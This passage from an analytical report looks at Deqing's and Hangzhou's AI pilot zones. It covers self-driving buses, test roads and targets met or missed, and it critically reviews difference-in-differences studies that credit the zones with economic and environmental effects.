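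Deqing, with its many mapping companies, could therefore offer carmakers mapping services as well as test roads, if the companies had the right licences. It is unclear how much of this work went to firms in Deqing. In December 2026 the province gave Hangzhou a related task. According to 财闻's *浙江：积极推动L3级及以上级别自动驾驶车型研发布局与生产制造* (2026), the provincial plan for 2026 to 2028 has Hangzhou testing crowd-sourced map updates, in which vehicles report road changes as they drive.

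### Six buses and three sets of authorities

Deqing's most visible self-driving service began on 30 December 2023, with six small buses in Geographical Information Town. Each bus carries about nine passengers and has a range of about 180 km. A bus leaves every half hour. If that applies in each direction, the service offers about 18 seats an hour each way, fewer than one ordinary city bus has.

Two accounts link the buses to different government projects. Huzhou's transport bureau presented them in *智能公交上路 湖州德清智慧出行示范县创建加速* (2024) as part of a "smart travel demonstration county", a project under a national transport programme. *6 unmanned buses begin operations in Deqing* (2024), paid content in China Daily, calls them the first commercial operation in the industry ministry's connected-vehicle zone, which was approved in April 2023. Neither account mentions the science ministry or the AI pilot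 zone.

The industry ministry chose Deqing for a second scheme in 2024, a joint pilot with Hangzhou and Tongxiang. The aim is to link vehicles, road equipment and a central computing platform, according to China Daily's *Tongxiang chosen as pilot city for integrated vehicle-road-cloud system*. Much more is known about the two partners' work on the pilot than about Deqing's.

Tongxiang planned to run six self-driving buses on three lines during the World Internet Conference in November 2026, with safety drivers on board. Each bus had already covered more than 7,000 km in tests. The city had equipped two roads for the buses and planned to equip six more. The company in charge said it wanted to create a model for other counties to copy. The science ministry gave Deqing a very similar job in 2019.

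Hangzhou's Yuhang district had 13 self-driving buses on four free lines by October 2026. 白, 韩 and 唐 (2026) reported in *“车路云一体化”2.0项目智慧场景落地 余杭自动驾驶公交线路“上新”* that the lines had carried over 13,000 riders. Seven weeks later, 周, 李 and 唐 (2026) reported in *余杭“车路云一体化”2.0驶入城市日常* that the same four lines had carried over 100,000.

If both figures were right, the buses would have carried around 1,700 people a day between the two counts, or about 130 per bus, after carrying only 13,000 in total before that. That seems unlikely, so one figure is probably wrong, or the two articles count riders differently.

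Yuhang also received special central government funding for the pilot at the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether Deqing did. No figures have been found for the Deqing buses' ridership, distance driven, accidents or running costs, and it is not known whether they still carry safety drivers. Without this information, it is hard to say whether the service is useful transport or mainly a display.

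The two later steps in Deqing matter more to companies testing vehicles than to passengers. In February 2025 a local company and Alibaba Cloud connected the DeepSeek language model to the county's control platform, which collects data from its connected vehicles and roads. China Daily's *Huzhou integrates DeepSeek into intelligent driving industry* (2025), another piece of paid content, describes only one use for the model, answering companies' questions about test procedures and the documents they need. This could save some time, but it doesn't involve driving the cars.

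The test track extension is probably more important. In June 2025 workers were laying the last layer of asphalt on a long straight and an open area for testing vehicle handling. Huzhou Today's *“Smart Vehicles” Got “New Testing Ground”* reported that the track would allow tests at up to 140 km/h, enough for most motorway conditions. The builders expected to finish that month, though no report confirms that they did.

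In November 2026 the county was still promoting connected vehicles as one of its industrial clusters. *校地企协同发力 浙江机电职业技术大学与德清共探产教融合新路径* (钱斌 and 陈明月, 2026), a piece from the county's publicity department, describes connected vehicles and high-end equipment as a good match for a vocational university's courses. It gives no figures for the connected-vehicle cluster.

Songyang, a mountain county in south-west Zhejiang, was not on the January 2022 list of AI pilot zones. Yet its self-driving vehicles had covered more than 230,000 km by August 2026, and a factory there delivers nearly 5,800 driverless vehicles a year, according to *大山里驶出无人车* (李景, 2026). A county could evidently build a substantial self-driving industry without the science ministry's title, though the title may still have helped Deqing.

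### What became of the targets

Without Deqing's construction plan, the best available targets come from other plans, and the transport project's are the most specific. By 2025 Deqing was to have more than 150 km of roads with smart equipment, at least ten kinds of self-driving use, and a complete system of closed, open and virtual tests.

| Target | Set in | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
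| Closed track of 172 mu | County promises, June 2019 | September 2019 | Opened on 25 October 2019 |
| At least 900 km of test roads | County promises, June 2019 | End of 2019 | 949.3 km opened on 25 October 2019 |
| All roads open to tests | County promises, June 2019 | 2020 | Total still 949.3 km in January 2024; **unclear whether this was every road** |
| Industry fund of at least 5 billion yuan | County promises, June 2019 | none | A fund of 1 billion yuan reported in January 2024 |
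| Core AI output of 5 billion yuan | County AI plan | 2022 | No report found |
| More than 150 km of equipped roads | Transport project | 2025 | No report found |
| Ten or more kinds of self-driving use | Transport project | 2025 | 18 applications "laid out" by January 2024, **number in use unknown** |

The county kept its promises on the track and the first 900 km of roads. It is less clear whether it set up the fund it promised in 2019, because the 1 billion yuan fund may be a smaller version of that one or a separate fund for connected vehicles.

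The transport bureau's notice describes the 18 applications with the verb *buju* (布局), which can mean that the county had planned or positioned them without yet running them, so the number alone does not show success. The shuttle buses are the only application the notice describes in operation, and the only one the evidence so far supports, though ten uses by the end of 2025 are possible.

The county claims to have China's largest vehicle-road network, but even 150 km of equipped roads would be only about 16 percent of its test network. On the rest, a self-driving car would have to rely mainly on its own sensors and map. Partial coverage may still be reasonable, since equipment is far more useful at busy junctions than on empty lanes.

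In January 2025 周国辉 called for a mapping and connected-vehicle cluster worth 60 billion yuan, the second largest of the four clusters he listed, after high-end equipment. Deqing attracted 11 projects related to self-driving in 2023, but their value and how many went ahead are unknown.

### Farming and county government

The vehicle schemes provide little information about Deqing's other two themes. The reported tasks of the industry ministry's pilots and the reported targets of the transport project do not cover farming. BeiDou positioning can guide tractors as well as buses, so farmers could benefit from the same infrastructure. Finding out whether they did would require comparing yields, labour or chemical use on farms with and without the technology.

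Deqing's best-known project in county government also grew out of mapping. Officials in the village of Wusi put data on planning, the environment and public services on a single digital map, and the county later extended the system to other villages. Officials can use it to look up land use, sensor readings and local problems, information that was previously spread across departments.

Much of this is mapping and data sharing, and it is unclear how much AI adds. It may still be the easiest part of Deqing's work for other counties to copy, because it doesn't require a test track or a self-driving industry. Before copying it, a county would want to know what the system cost and whether officials now fix problems faster.

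## What evaluations of the pilot zones show

Hangzhou and Deqing each had to send the science ministry a summary every December, and the ministry was to assess both zones later. No summary, assessment, score or ranking for either zone has been found. The ministry may have assessed them without publishing the results.

Deqing has done well in official evaluations of other schemes. In 2023 it came first among 117 county-level areas in a national programme, begun in 2020, to bring digital technology to the countryside, according to China Daily's *Deqing leads nation in digital rural construction* (2023). Its zone for satellite positioning and mapping, one of Zhejiang's own "future industry pilot zones", was rated "excellent" in a provincial evaluation, according to the Huzhou government's *Huzhou's Future Industry Pilot Zone Rated 'Excellent' in Provincial Evaluation*.

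These results suggest a capable county government, but they are weak evidence about the AI pilot zone. Three other places in Zhejiang also got high marks in the national evaluation: Lin'an, which is a district of Hangzhou, and Pinghu and Cixi, which are in neither pilot zone.

That leaves statistical studies by academics, who mostly use a method called difference-in-differences.

### A small example of the method

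Suppose City A becomes a pilot zone in 2020 and City B does not. The invented figures below show each city's AI revenue in billions of yuan.

| | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (pilot zone) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| City B | 60 | 80 | +20 |

City A, a pilot zone, gained 30 billion, while City B gained 20 billion without the status. Difference-in-differences subtracts City B's gain from City A's, and the difference of 10 billion is the estimated effect of the pilot zone. City A's larger industry at the start doesn't affect the result, because the method only compares changes.

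The answer is right only if City A would also have gained 20 billion without the status. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If City A's stronger AI industry would have gained 28 billion anyway, the true effect is 2 billion and the method overstates it fivefold.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure growth. In percentage terms, City A grew by 30 percent and City B by 33 percent, so the status now seems to have slowed growth slightly. This is a concern for the pilot zones because most of them are much larger than the average Chinese city.

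The ministry approved zones in 2019, 2020 and 2021, so researchers use a staggered version of difference-in-differences, in which each city counts as treated from the year it was approved. The usual regression accounts for lasting differences between cities and for changes that affect the whole country in a given year. But it uses cities approved in 2019 as a comparison for those approved in 2021. If the status is still speeding up growth in the earlier group, the regression subtracts some of the effect it is meant to measure. Newer methods avoid this by comparing treated cities only with places that do not have the status at the time.

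### Five studies and the size of their effects

Jiang, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Unlocking Green Growth*, studied 267 cities from 2007 to 2023. They measured green economic efficiency, an index of how much a city produces from its capital, labour and energy, with deductions for pollution. They found that pilot status raised the index by 0.132, which they described as about 13 percent. But the average city scores 0.348, so the increase is about 38 percent of the average.

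A local AI policy seems unlikely to have had such a large effect in five years at most. The paper's other methods give much smaller estimates of 0.047, using a newer staggered method, and 0.022, comparing pilot cities with similar cities.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Narrow the Urban–Rural Income Inequality?* (2026) covers 257 places from 2012 to 2023 and measures inequality as average urban income divided by average rural income. Pilot status reduced this ratio by 0.084, which the paper presents as an 8.41 percent fall in inequality. The fall is actually about 3.7 percent, because the average ratio is 2.275. The result held after matching, with a newer staggered method, and without the data for 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

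*Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* (Sang, Loganathan and Lin, 2026) studies listed firms from 2014 to 2024, using an index that combines return on assets with a social responsibility rating. Firms in pilot zones gained 0.0196 on this index, or about 4.5 percent of the average score. Matching and newer methods gave estimates between 0.014 and 0.042. That range is wide, but even the lowest estimate is nearly three-quarters of the main one, so this result is more stable than the one for green efficiency.

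One of their checks is less reassuring than they suggest. They broke the estimate down into the separate comparisons behind it and found that the problematic ones, which use earlier pilot cities as the comparison group, carried only 3.5 percent of the weight. But the comparisons they list average only about 0.004, a fifth of their main estimate, and they do not explain the gap.

In *How Does the Construction of New Generation of National AI Innovative Development Pilot Zones...*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 30 provinces from 2013 to 2022 and found that carbon emissions relative to GDP fell by 6.9 percent in provinces with a pilot zone. The estimate barely changed when they left out Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Chongqing, or accounted for China's carbon trading schemes.

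The fifth study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?* (Luo and Wu, 2026), uses an official Chinese term for growth driven by advanced technology. It reports that pilot status raised a city-level index of these forces by at least 5.84 percent, with a larger effect in cities with stronger technology. The index includes technology and data, which were also among the ministry's entry conditions, so cities that met those conditions could well have been improving faster on the index even without pilot status.

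| Study | Main estimate | Relative to the average | After matching | Deqing in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | +0.132 | +38% | +0.022 (6%) | Not stated |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Narrow the Urban–Rural Income Inequality?* | −0.084 | −3.7% | Still negative | Separate, treated from 2019 |
| Sang and colleagues | +0.0196 | +4.5% | +0.014 (3%) | **All of Huzhou** treated from 2021 |
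| Wang and colleagues | −6.9% | −6.9% | No matching | **All of Zhejiang** treated from 2019 |

### What the averages can tell us about Hangzhou and Deqing

Each of these estimates is an average over all the zones in the study. If the average gain is 4 percent, Hangzhou's own gain could be 10 percent or zero.

Some papers report results for smaller groups of cities, which are slightly more relevant to Hangzhou. For provincial capitals and other high-ranking cities, Jiang and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.067, about half their headline figure. The income study found a stronger effect in eastern China, where Hangzhou is, but no clear effect in places with many university students relative to their population. Hangzhou is almost certainly one of those places, so it is hard to say what the study implies for the city.

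Deqing is harder to evaluate because it is a county, and most Chinese statistics of this kind cover prefecture-level cities. The income study handles this best, by counting Deqing separately. Its summary statistics imply 69 treated observations, the exact number expected if the study included Deqing from 2019 and left out Shenzhen. Shenzhen has no rural districts, so it has no urban-rural gap to measure. But only five of the 69 observations are from Deqing, so the average would be much the same if nothing had changed there.

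Sang and colleagues instead treat the whole of Huzhou as a pilot zone, so they count companies outside Deqing as pilot-zone firms although the zone never covered them. They also date the zone's approval to November 2020, a year late. Because they count approvals after September from the following year, firms in Huzhou become treated only in 2021, and any listed firms in Deqing count as untreated throughout 2020.

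The carbon study is even less precise because it treats emissions from all of Zhejiang, including mountainous Songyang, as if they came from a pilot zone. A change in the provincial total would be almost no evidence of what happened in one county.

Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they handled Deqing. Their summary statistics imply 56 treated observations, but the 17 pilot cities would give 69 if each were counted from its year of approval. Counting all 18 zones from the year after approval, with Huzhou in place of Deqing, gives 56. They may have done this, but other combinations would also give 56.

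### Strong cities and weak comparisons

The ministry chose cities that were already strong in AI, and the researchers know that this could bias their results. To address this, they mainly check whether pilot cities were already improving faster than other cities before approval. The studies of green efficiency, incomes, companies and carbon all report no significant difference in earlier trends.

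This check makes a large difference in earlier trends less likely, but it can't show that the cities would have stayed on parallel paths after 2019. The pandemic began soon after the first approvals, and the boom in large AI models followed in late 2022. Both could have affected big technology centres differently from other cities, even without pilot zones. Leaving out 2020, as the income study did, removes only part of the pandemic's effect, because China kept strict controls until the end of 2022.

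Matching addresses the selection problem more directly. Jiang and colleagues paired pilot cities with others of similar wealth, population, urbanisation and financial development. Their estimate fell by 84 percent, even though they did not match on AI companies or researchers, which mattered more to the ministry. It also fell by half when they looked only at high-ranking cities. Much of the main estimated effect therefore seems to come from comparing large cities with small ones.

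Sang and colleagues matched individual firms by features such as size and debt. The firms being compared are therefore more alike, but a firm in Hangzhou still has Zhejiang University and Alibaba nearby, and its match may be in a city with neither.

Another approach is to find an "instrument", something that made pilot status more likely but could not have affected the outcome in any other way. Three of the studies try this, and none of the instruments is convincing:

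- Jiang and colleagues use the number of telephones in a city in 1984, combined with later internet use. Their estimate rises to 0.504, more than the average city's entire score.
- The income study multiplies the number of post offices in 1984 by the previous year's pilot status. Pilot status is part of the instrument, so the selection problem is still there.
- Wang and colleagues use the density of optical fibre, which could affect a province's economy and emissions in many other ways. Their estimate becomes about 40 times as large as the main one. Read on the same logarithmic scale, it would mean that pilot zones cut carbon intensity by about 94 percent.

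The researchers also run placebo tests, in which they assign imaginary pilot status to randomly chosen places hundreds of times, and find that the effect disappears. But most random draws are mostly ordinary cities, so the tests mainly show that the real pilot cities differ from ordinary ones, which was already known. Drawing the imaginary zones only from large cities with strong technology industries would be much more informative.

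The income study's second placebo test moves each approval one year earlier. The false dates give an effect of −0.050, about 60 percent of the real estimate. The study treats this as a pass because the effect is not statistically significant. But the test is not much help either way, because the treatment period for a zone with a false start in 2018 still includes all the real years from 2019, so some effect would appear even if the policy worked exactly as claimed.

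*Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* (2025) found gains of 1.7 and 1.4 percent in two measures of firms' green innovation. It argues that selection bias is less of a problem than it seems, because central authorities designated the zones from above and did not choose them for their green record. The point about green records has some merit, but "from above" is misleading because local governments applied with plans they had written themselves. Cities that were good at digital technology could also have been improving faster at green technology.

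These studies make it fairly likely that pilot cities improved more than other places on several measures, but they are much weaker evidence that pilot status was the cause. If pilot status did have an effect, the smaller estimates from matching are probably closer to the truth than the headline figures.

### Two schemes, mostly the same cities

Hangzhou joined the industry ministry's AI application zones in February 2021. Ten of the science ministry's 17 pilot cities, including Hangzhou, are in both schemes. Only Nanjing and Qingdao have an application zone but no pilot zone.

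*Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* (Han, Sun and Zhong, 2025) used the same method to study the application zones, with data on 283 cities from 2012 to 2023. It concluded that the industry ministry's scheme had improved urban innovation. Some papers therefore credit the science ministry's designation and others the industry ministry's, largely on the basis of the same cities.

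The studies that account for other policies choose different ones. Jiang and colleagues control for a national broadband programme, which hardly changes their estimate. Sang and colleagues exclude firms affected by the smart city and big data pilots, which raises the estimated effect to 0.034 but halves their sample. The income study does not adjust for other policies. None of the four studies in the table separates the pilot zones from the application zones, the most obvious overlap.

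A study could test whether the science ministry's title has an effect by itself by looking only at the seven cities with a pilot zone and no application zone: Hefei, Chongqing, Xi'an, Suzhou, Zhengzhou, Shenyang and Harbin. This would leave out Hangzhou.

Some papers seem to confuse the schemes. Lili Wang (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship*, describes the pilot zones but lists the cities in the industry ministry's scheme, so Hangzhou appears under 2021 and Deqing is missing. The paper reports that the policy made young people 13.7 percentage points more likely to be entrepreneurs. Its summary statistics imply that only two of its 3,794 observations come from a pilot city after approval, so the result deserves almost no weight. The green innovation study also wrongly names Nanjing as a pilot zone.

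The number of positive findings also calls for caution, because researchers have tested many outcomes on the same few cities, including efficiency, incomes, company performance and carbon emissions. If pilot status had no effect, researchers testing 20 unrelated outcomes would still expect about one to pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. Journals also tend to prefer positive results.

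The outcomes are also related. A single difference between pilot cities and other cities after 2019, such as a faster recovery from the pandemic, could produce an apparent effect in several papers. Five positive studies of the pilot zones are therefore much less persuasive than five positive studies of separate policies in separate places would be.

### Studying one place at a time

None of the studies above gives a separate estimate for Hangzhou or Deqing. A method called synthetic control could provide one. For Hangzhou, a researcher would compare the city with a weighted average of other cities, perhaps half of one and a quarter each of two more, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracked Hangzhou before 2019. Any later gap between Hangzhou and that average would be the estimated effect of pilot zone status.

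This would be difficult for Hangzhou because most cities with a comparable AI industry are pilot zones themselves, and Nanjing and Qingdao have the industry ministry's title. The researcher would also need a consistent measure of success over many years, which the city's changing AI revenue figures do not provide. Patents or wages might work better.

Deqing is a more promising case, since it is the only county in the scheme and there are many other counties to compare it with. The national digital countryside programme complicates the comparison because it started only months after Deqing became a pilot zone. But a researcher could take the comparison counties from that same programme, leaving out Lin'an and any others inside pilot cities. Rural incomes or new company registrations would be reasonable outcomes to measure.

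The comparison would have to stop in early 2023, before the industry ministry approved Deqing's connected-vehicle zone. With one county and little more than three years of data, a modest effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A researcher could repeat the comparison for every comparison county, as if each had received the status, and see whether Deqing's gap was unusually large.
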